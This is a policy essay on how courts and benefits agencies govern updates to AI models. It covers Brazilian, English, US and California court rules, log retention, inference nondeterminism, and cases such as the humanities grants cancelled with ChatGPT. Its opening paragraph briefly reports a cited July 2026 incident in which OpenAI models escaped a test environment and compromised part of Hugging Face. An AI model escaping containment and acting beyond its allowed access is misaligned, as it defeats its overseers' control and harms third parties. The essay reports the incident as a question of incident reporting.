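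Critics on the other side worry that serious failures will go unreported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concludes that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The incident arose from a model company's internal test, so it does not show that courts' tools will have the same gap. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

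Both complaints are partly justified for court and benefits tools. The Act requires a lot of documentation, but a provider could produce all of it without ever comparing refusal rates with a fixed baseline. The narrow definition of a reportable breach is sensibly meant to spare authorities thousands of reports that need no action. But it also weakens early warning, which the European Commission gives as the first aim of incident reporting, because a pattern has to become large before anyone must report it.

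The Commission could easily reduce this problem by using its monitoring template to ask providers to record the date of every model change, keep one baseline from before the first change, and state how large a shift in outcomes will trigger an investigation. The template will be voluntary, so a court that wants these measures should also put them in its contract.

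## Do courts' own AI rules cover model updates?

Brazil's rules for its courts explicitly cover model updates. California's court rule does not mention them, and public accounts of the English and US federal rules describe approving tools, not individual versions of them. Courts write these rules themselves because executive-branch policies such as OMB's M-25-21 do not bind them. Most of these rules rely on the judge to check the tool's output, but a judge is much more likely to notice a false citation than a small shift in output across hundreds of cases.

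### Brazil's rule on versions

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, has AI rules that apply to the whole judiciary except the Supreme Federal Court (Tamer, 2025, *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*). Article 5 of the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires courts to check that a tool respects fundamental rights at every stage of its life, including "as atualizações e eventuais retreinamentos" (updates and any retraining).

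Under Article 21, an electronic case system that uses AI must list on its main screen the models in use, their versions and the date the court last revised the list. The court must revise the list at least every 12 months, or "sempre que houver alteração significativa nos modelos ou em suas versões" (whenever there is a significant change in the models or their versions). If licences prevent a court from depositing a tool's source code with the CNJ, the court must name the tool's language models, their versions and their suppliers.

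A court cannot follow these rules without knowing which version it runs, so it has a strong reason to demand dated model names from its vendor. But the resolution does not define "version" or "significant". A court could list an alias, or decide that a move like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, which reversed the Wyoming cases, was too small to record. Article 5 also sets no test cases or pass mark for the rights check, so after an update one court might rerun a full regression suite and another might just write a paragraph saying it found no problem.

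The strictest duties probably do not apply to most rented models. A high-risk tool needs an impact assessment, automatic logs where technically possible, and an updated registry entry for each relevant version. But courts may not use private or external language models for high-risk purposes, such as reaching conclusions about how a rule applies to the facts. They may use them for low-risk work, such as summarising documents and drafting text under a judge's instructions. A new version that left the daughter's letter out of its summaries would therefore fall under the lighter duties. The court would still have to review the tool periodically, partly to check that technological changes had not made it high-risk.

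A national committee sets the audit protocol. When courts identify an incident that harms a system's operation, data security or services, they must report it within 72 hours. Like GSA's seven-day rule, this deadline doesn't help with a change that nobody has noticed.

Judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped draft it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically. A party who can see the main screen learns which versions the court uses, but not which one it used in a particular case. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can obtain audit and monitoring reports.

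### Approving a tool by name

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales promises "strict safeguards and robust testing" in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, offer enterprise data protection and have web access disabled. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new product or use can go ahead.

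A new model inside an approved product is arguably neither a new product nor a new use. Microsoft could replace the model behind Copilot without moving the tool's data out of the UK or turning on web access. Scottish Legal News does not mention a repeat assessment after an update. But the steering group oversees deployment as well as testing, so it could decide to treat a model change as a new product.

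Disabling web access also makes the model version more important, because a tool without a document search depends on its training data for recent law. A swap like StateChat's, which made the training cutoff 13 months earlier, could remove a year of rulings from a judge's tool.

The US federal courts' guidance is looser. Their AI task force circulated interim guidance on July 31, 2025, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate as "general, non-technical suggestions". The task force recommends that judges and staff independently verify all AI output, avoid delegating core judicial functions and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use "locally approved AI tools". The letter doesn't mention model versions or repeat tests, but the judiciary has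 not published the guidance itself, which may contain more detail.

More guidance may follow within a year. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the task force, said in September 2026 that it had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, according to *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report. A separate effort to write rules for AI in litigation would not fill the gap, and officials may shelve it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

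California has a binding rule, but it is weakest when judges decide cases, which is where litigants have the most at stake. Under Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), every court that allows generative AI had to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025. The policy must cover court staff, but it must cover judges only for work other than deciding cases. When judges decide cases, a separate standard lists what they "should" do, such as taking reasonable steps to verify AI material. New York's interim policy, by contrast, covers all court functions and devices, according to New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025).

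Neither California text mentions versions, updates or tests of the AI tool. A court must label a work it gives the public if the final version "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", and the label must identify the system. "ChatGPT", without a version number, would presumably be enough, and the work would not need a label if a clerk had rewritten one paragraph. Lagerlof's *California Courts To Adopt Generative AI Policies* reports that the Judicial Council decided against keeping a full list of approved tools because the technology changes too fast. That is a fair reason to keep product names out of a rule that takes months to amend. Brazil avoids the problem by putting the names in a registry and on a screen, which staff can update the same day.

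International guidance is broader. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) recommends risk assessments before any deployment, pilots with metrics, continuous monitoring and "the ability to reverse course if necessary". A court that rents its model can reverse course only if its contract keeps the old version available. UNESCO's guidelines for courts emphasise human oversight and auditability, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*.

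| | What courts approve or register | Check before use | Repeat after an update | Who monitors | What a party can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Tools, with model versions | Audit where possible | Rights check, with no set test | Each court and a national committee | Versions in use; mention in a decision is optional |
| England and Wales | Tools | Testing and assessment | Not reported | Steering group chaired by a judge | Not reported |
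| US federal courts | Tools, court by court | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Whatever the judge chooses to disclose |
| California | Tools, if a court chooses | Silent | Silent | Silent | System name, if a public work is entirely AI-generated |
| Council of Europe (advice) | Customised tools preferred | Risk assessment and pilot | Continuous monitoring, with ability to reverse course | Court and justice administration | That the court uses AI |

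"Not reported" means that the official letter or press accounts mention no such duty.

### Tools that courts have bought or built

Many courts already use products whose models they do not control. An October 2025 survey of Council of Europe countries received responses from 33 of 43. Of these, 46 percent confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Within that group, 74 percent reported standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52 percent reported customised ones.

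Italy's Ministry of Justice tested Microsoft 365 Copilot for judges. The judicial council (CSM) reviewed the results and allowed the tool to be used on court documents, on conditions that include anonymising them and checking every output. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice*, the CSM also criticised the tool for filling gaps with unsupported inferences instead of reporting what it could not find. On April 29, 2026, for example, Copilot included a nonexistent municipality while cataloguing property lists.

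This is unusually frank, and the example would make a good regression test. Microsoft's assurances, as Il Sole 24 Ore lists them, cover where the data is stored, its separation from other customers' data and its exclusion from training, but not which model the tool uses. If Microsoft changes that model, the April error may disappear or others may replace it, and the CSM's assessment would no longer describe the tool. The CSM has asked for a joint framework with the ministry for testing AI systems, which could include a new test after each model change.

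Quebec's Superior Court instead created its own tools for judges, with extensive training. After the pilot, 84 percent of participating judges considered AI compatible with their role and 89 percent wanted to keep using it, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026). These figures measure the judges' opinions, not the tools' accuracy. They would do little to help a court decide whether to accept a new model version, since judges might like a version that writes more smoothly but leaves out more evidence.

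US appeals courts use AI for narrower tasks. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use it to check tens of thousands of filings for compliance with procedural and technical requirements. The Ninth Circuit also uses it to convert handwritten filings into readable text, which helps because people without lawyers filed 49 percent of its appeals last year. An update to either tool could cause harm before a judge considers the arguments. If a new version misread "I was not told" as "I was now told", the typed sentence would look normal, and only someone who compared it with the handwriting would find the error.

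### Can a judge verify everything?

Courts justify light rules by saying that the judge, not the tool, decides the case. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that, under the English position statement, judges must check and approve any AI output they use in their work and stay fully accountable for it. This rule applies to a new model version from the first day, even if the vendor doesn't announce the update, and it makes clear who is accountable for the decision. A judge who looks up every citation will also catch an invented ruling that a regression suite missed.

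But judges do not always check. According to InternetUA, two judges acknowledged that AI had helped prepare court documents containing errors, and the federal judiciary later described its guidance to the Senate.

The amount of checking a tool needs can also change when its model is updated. Rose reports that the English pilots examined "the degree of human checking required". An answer based on one version may be wrong for the next. Suppose a pilot shows that judges can rely on an AI-written chronology after checking one entry in ten against the file, but a later version starts leaving out undated letters. Checking the listed entries won't reveal the missing ones. To find them, the judge would have to read the whole file, which is the work the court wanted the tool to reduce.

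Even perfect checking of each output can miss a change in the pattern of decisions. Suppose 60 judges use AI summaries to decide applications for permission to appeal, and each judge decides 20 a month. The old version of the model starts each summary with the applicant's best argument, and the new one starts with the lower court's reasons. Every summary is accurate and complete, but the new order makes judges slightly more sceptical, and the share of applications they grant falls from 30 to 25 percent.

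| | Applications a month | Grants before | Grants after | Typical monthly variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20 | 6 | 5 | About 2 |
| Whole court | 1,200 | 360 | 300 | About 16 |

An additional 720 people a year would be refused permission, yet no judge could notice one fewer grant a month, and none has approved anything false. An appeal would not reveal the cause either, because the higher court also sees one file at a time. The court's administrators could see the drop within a month or two, but only if they knew when the model had changed and compared the totals before and after.

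The numbers are invented, and a summary's order may affect real judges less. Judges can also reduce the effect by forming a view before they consult the tool. Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal recommends that judges who use AI do their own research first and use AI to check it, according to Law Times. He referred to studies suggesting that people who start with AI understand the problem poorly. His approach gives a new model version much less influence, but it also saves less time.

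### Keeping ministries and vendors at a distance

Judges have good reason to limit who monitors their tools. The state prosecutes crimes and defends its own decisions on benefits and visas. If a ministry could choose a court's model, edit its instructions or see which suggestions judges rejected, one party to those cases could influence the court. A document from the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) records the view that it is "constitutionally illegitimate" for a government to dominate the courts' computer system through an institute that the justice ministry supervises.

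Ministries often supply the tools that courts use. In December 2025, a justice minister was asked what assessment the government had made of AI in the courts of England and Wales. The minister replied that "The independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). But Scottish Legal News reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to test AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research for Crown Court judges. If the ministry manages the supplier and the judges write the rules, each may assume that the other is testing updates.

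CEPEJ wants the public authority that provides the judiciary's information technology to have exclusive control of its data and infrastructure. That would prevent vendors from controlling them, but in some countries the authority is the ministry. Italy's ministry, for instance, runs the Copilot service and decides which other systems judges may use, which is why the CSM's request for a joint testing framework is important.

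Brazil gives the judiciary more control. Only representatives of the CNJ, the courts, judicial schools and judges' associations can vote on its national AI committee. The bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak but not vote. This protects the courts from outside pressure, but it denies a vote to the people most likely to notice a shift against defendants. The bar, prosecutors and other authorised bodies can still ask the committee to consider an audit if there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights.

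Judicial independence is a reason for courts to monitor models themselves rather than leave them unmonitored. A vendor that replaces a model without notice changes what judges read without their agreement. A judicial council could test each new version on invented cases and compare outcomes by model version rather than by judge, to evaluate the tool and not the judges using it. To make that comparison, courts would have to record which version each judge used in each case.

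## Can an AI-assisted decision be reconstructed after the model is retired?

An agency can show what a retired model wrote about a claim if it saved the text. It usually can't run the model again once the vendor has withdrawn it, and it can rarely establish why the model gave a particular answer. Many appeals need only the saved text, but the rules on keeping it are weak. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, and US guidance may let agencies delete an AI draft as soon as the final decision exists.

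### Showing, rerunning and explaining

Suppose the claims agency refuses someone the cooking allowance on September 14, 2026. The vendor retires the model on December 1, and a tribunal hears the appeal in June 2027. The tribunal might want to see what the assistant wrote, have someone run the file again, or learn why the assistant proposed a refusal, and each of these requires something different.

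| What the agency keeps | To show the output | To run the tool again | To explain the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and the caseworker's edits | Needed | Needed for comparison | Needed |
| Input files | Needed to spot omissions | Needed | Needed |
| Instructions and retrieved documents | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Model version and settings | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Weights and serving software | Not needed | Needed | Needed for tests with altered files |

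Asking a model to explain an earlier answer produces new text that may have little to do with what caused the answer. In Posner and Saran's tests, one instruction changed GPT-4o's explanation without changing the outcome. A better method, which requires the retired model's weights, is to run the file many times with and without one fact changed. If the assistant proposed refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the daughter's letter in handwriting, but in only 3 of 20 with the same letter typed, the handwriting probably mattered.

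### Why the same weights can give a different answer

A language model scores each possible next token by adding many rounded numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that mathematically identical calculations can give different results when the order of operations changes. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

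Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are tiny. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this happening even at temperature zero, depending on whether a server processes a request alone or in a batch. Willison (2025) quotes research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concludes that hosted models are inconsistent mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells a code-editing model, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

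The hardware a model runs on can also affect its output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially between them when the model used BF16, a 16-bit number format, and hardly at all when it used 32 bits per number. An expert who reran a claim on newer chips could therefore get a different answer from the same weights.

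Exact reruns are possible if whoever runs the model prepares for them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with a deterministic mode, which keeps the order of calculations the same regardless of batch size. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), such systems produce bit-for-bit identical outputs across repeated runs. Morph puts the overhead at about 34 percent. But the agency needs to have used this mode for the original decision. If it turns the mode on only for the appeal, it will get the same answer on every rerun, but that answer may differ from the one the caseworker saw.

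An inexact rerun can still show how typical the original answer was. If the old version proposes refusing the claim in 97 of 100 runs, chance had little effect on the original proposal, but if it does so in only 55, chance had a large effect.

A successor model can't provide this evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave opposite results under the Wyoming rule, so a tribunal that used one to reconstruct the other's decision would have got the wrong result. A successor might offer a second opinion on whether the claimant qualifies, but that wouldn't show what the retired model did.

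### What a US court reviews

US courts judge an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave at the time and on the whole record, which includes everything its decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. In a recent case about humanities grants, the record came to include ChatGPT's output.

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how officials chose them. Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history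 of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

DOGE staff sent the termination letters in the name of the endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. The letter McMahon reproduces cites the agency's priorities and the president's agenda as its reasons and mentions neither ChatGPT nor DEI.

When grantees sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which disclosed the use of AI. In December 2025, the court ruled that this record was incomplete. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first to describe the use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that Judge McMahon ruled for the grantees in May 2026 and permanently blocked the terminations. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. PBS's *Judge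 finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument".

The judgment rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, not on poor record-keeping. Fox's spreadsheets preserved the question, the grant descriptions and the answers, so the court could compare them without running ChatGPT again. The spreadsheets don't show why ChatGPT answered as it did. McMahon would not have been surprised if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. Someone could have tested this by giving the same model the same descriptions with a neutral question, but only while OpenAI still offered that model.

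### Scores that nobody could check

An earlier case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, concerned scores that people outside the vendor could not recalculate. Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the district rated teachers partly on a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their students' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores.

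In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers in a 1982 case. The controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Smith thought the teachers had the same right to test the evidence against them. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not then dismiss people over secret scores they had no fair way to challenge.

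This ruling was not final. Smith let the claim about fair procedure continue and rejected the others, and the parties settled that October, according to Education Week (2017).

Retired weights are like the missing urine samples when a model's output is the main evidence against someone, as a fraud or reoffending score can be. The comparison is weaker for the claims assistant, because the evidence there is the medical reports and the daughter's letter, which a tribunal can read without the model. Losing the model is therefore a much stronger ground for challenging an unexplained score than for challenging a refusal based on documents the agency still has.

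### Reasons and explanations in Europe

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and national authorities generally have similar duties under national law. Two other rights are more specific to automated tools.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its ruling, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" and how the assessment used their data. Supplying only the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information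 to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" suggest that an agency has to explain the version that handled the claim, not its successor. The agency can test how different facts would have changed the result only while that version is available. An agency that expects requests for explanations could therefore rerun each refused file soon after the decision, with the disputed fact changed, and save the results.

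The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it may not cover a tool that only assists an official. But in an earlier case, the court held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The same reasoning might apply to an agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow the tool's advice.

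The second right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, also covers decisions that humans make using a high-risk tool's output. Under the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, people significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. It probably won't help many people before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

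Article 86 does not expressly require an agency to name the model version or rerun the tool. But an agency would struggle to explain the role of a summary it had deleted.

### Records that can disappear before an appeal

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk tools to log events automatically. It specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric tools, so the provider of a benefits tool might log the time of each use but not the output. But the logs must help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. Replacing the model may be such a modification, which is a good reason to record the model version.

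Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act require providers and deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under their control. These articles do not require a model company that is neither provider nor deployer to keep a log, even if it holds the only copy. Authorities can request a provider's logs, but the Act gives claimants no equivalent right. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the tool in general rather than any one decision.

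| Record or event | Time |
|---|---|
| Logs under the AI Act | At least 6 months |
| Recently retired OpenAI and Anthropic models, from launch to retirement | About 12 to 29 months |
| Humanities grants, from termination to the ruling on the incomplete record | 8½ months |
| Humanities grants, from termination to judgment | 13 months |
| Houston, from the end of the first school year with scores to the 2017 opinion | About 5 years |

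If the AI Act had applied to the humanities grants and DOGE had kept its logs for exactly six months, the logs would have been gone about 11 weeks before the court's ruling on the record. But the grantees had sued by then, and a lawsuit normally obliges the parties to preserve evidence. Short retention periods therefore most harm people who learn late that they have something to challenge.

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated August 21, 2026, states that using AI does not automatically create federal records. Whether a prompt or output counts as a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, shared it or put it into its own systems. Text that merely remains on a platform like ChatGPT may not count. Commercial models are not federal records, so the guidance gives agencies no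 duty to preserve their weights.

There are good reasons not to keep everything. Few of the questions that users abandon will ever matter. There are also many users, with government AI tools having more than 3.4 million in May 2026, according to an official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

Text that did influence a decision is the difficult case. An assistant's summary would probably be a federal record if a caseworker saved it and relied on it. However, agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff used to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency could try to put the summary in this category and delete it after finishing the refusal letter, but a court reviewing the refusal might consider the summary part of the whole record. The National Archives says its guidance does not cover the disclosure of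 electronic evidence in lawsuits, so an agency needs legal advice before it deletes such summaries.

The guidance also describes a better approach, under which an agency may require staff who handle freedom of information requests to save their search prompts in each case file. A benefits agency could require the same for every claim.

### A minimum decision record

The record should contain the exact text of the tool's input and output, because links to regulations or instructions may later lead to newer versions. This example for the September refusal is invented.

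| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Cooking allowance, refused September 14, 2026 |
| Files sent to the model | Two medical reports and a handwritten letter from the claimant's daughter; copies saved |
| Instructions | Version 12; full text saved |
| Documents added by the search | Allowance regulation and September 2024 ruling on spoken help; copies saved |
| Model | Dated version returned by the vendor: model-a-2026-03-02 |
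| Settings | Medium reasoning; 400-word limit; temperature not adjustable |
| Output | Proposes refusal because the claimant "can physically prepare a meal"; full text saved |
| Documents the caseworker opened | Both medical reports |
| Caseworker's changes | Accepted the proposal; reworded one sentence |
| Reasons sent to the claimant | Copy of the letter saved |
| Keep until | Every appeal has ended or the time for appealing has passed |

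A reviewer can find the problem without running the model. The letter reached the model and the search found the ruling, but the summary didn't mention the letter and the caseworker didn't open it. The record can't show whether the model misread the handwriting or dropped the letter to stay under the word limit. The claimant can win the appeal without knowing which happened, but the agency needs to know if it wants to prevent the same error.

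Storage is unlikely to be a serious problem. If the text for each claim took up 200 kilobytes, or roughly 30,000 words, 50,000 claims a year would need about 10 gigabytes, plus space for any scans the agency does not already keep. Privacy is a harder problem, because the records contain medical information and details of how staff work. The agency should limit access to the records and delete them when the last appeal is over. Staff should also know that a record of someone opening a document is only weak evidence that they read it.

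Courts need more privacy because a judge's AI drafts may reveal deliberations. A court could keep the drafts sealed and let an appeals court review the judgment and evidence as usual.

### Keeping the weights and letting experts use them

When the output is a score with no independent evidence behind it, the agency should try to preserve the model as well as the decision record, because the record alone is not enough. The simplest way is to host an open-weight model and archive the whole setup. If the agency also runs the model in a deterministic mode from the start, an expert can later reproduce the score exactly.

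A court or agency that rents a model depends on the vendor to preserve it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company existed, but this gives customers no right to run them. A contract could require the vendor to place a copy in escrow with an independent company, which would release it under agreed conditions. Vendors would probably resist, because a model's weights are among their most valuable secrets and they could not undo a leak.

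A more realistic contract term would require the vendor, for as long as people can appeal, to run specified files on the retired version if a court orders it. The vendor would also need to preserve the filters and serving software. The court could appoint an expert to choose the files and watch the runs. It could also keep trade secrets confidential, much as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling allows.

Few claimants could pay for this, and it would be out of proportion for one cooking allowance. It makes more sense in a test case for hundreds of people scored by the same version. The expert would also need the decision records, because the weights are of little use without knowing what information the tool received.

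### Are the caseworker's own reasons enough?

One can reasonably argue that tribunals don't need to reconstruct AI-assisted decisions. Officials have always relied on colleagues' notes and drafts, and nobody tries to reconstruct the thoughts of a retired caseworker. The refusal should stand if the letter gives lawful reasons that the evidence supports; otherwise, the claimant should win. Agencies could also argue that AI drafts are internal deliberations, which US courts often let them withhold.

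This works well if the caseworker has read the evidence and formed an independent view. Otherwise it can fail, as it did in the humanities case. A court that read only the signed letters there would never have learned how officials had selected the grants or that ChatGPT was involved. That case was extreme because officials were already looking for grants to cancel, but even an honest caseworker who relies on an incomplete summary can't mention the evidence it left out.

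In Houston, the district argued that a hearing officer could treat a teacher's score as just one factor. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score, given the district's goal of removing most teachers with low scores. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to match their classroom ratings to the scores, which the district denied. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output. Neither the Houston case nor Article 14 measures how often an AI draft changes a benefits decision.

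An agency shouldn't assume that a caseworker's signature makes the AI draft irrelevant until it has tested this on its own caseworkers. If a claimant disputes a refusal and the draft is missing, the fairest remedy is usually a fresh decision. A caseworker who has seen neither the draft nor the refusal letter decides from the original documents, and the agency backdates any award to the original claim. This takes less work than reconstructing a model, and it answers the claimant's main question, which is whether they qualify.

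However, a fresh decision helps only people who appeal. Other claimants may have lost the allowance because the same version left out a relative's letter, and most of them won't know. With decision records, the agency can search for refusals where the file contained such a letter but the summary didn't mention it, and reopen those claims itself.
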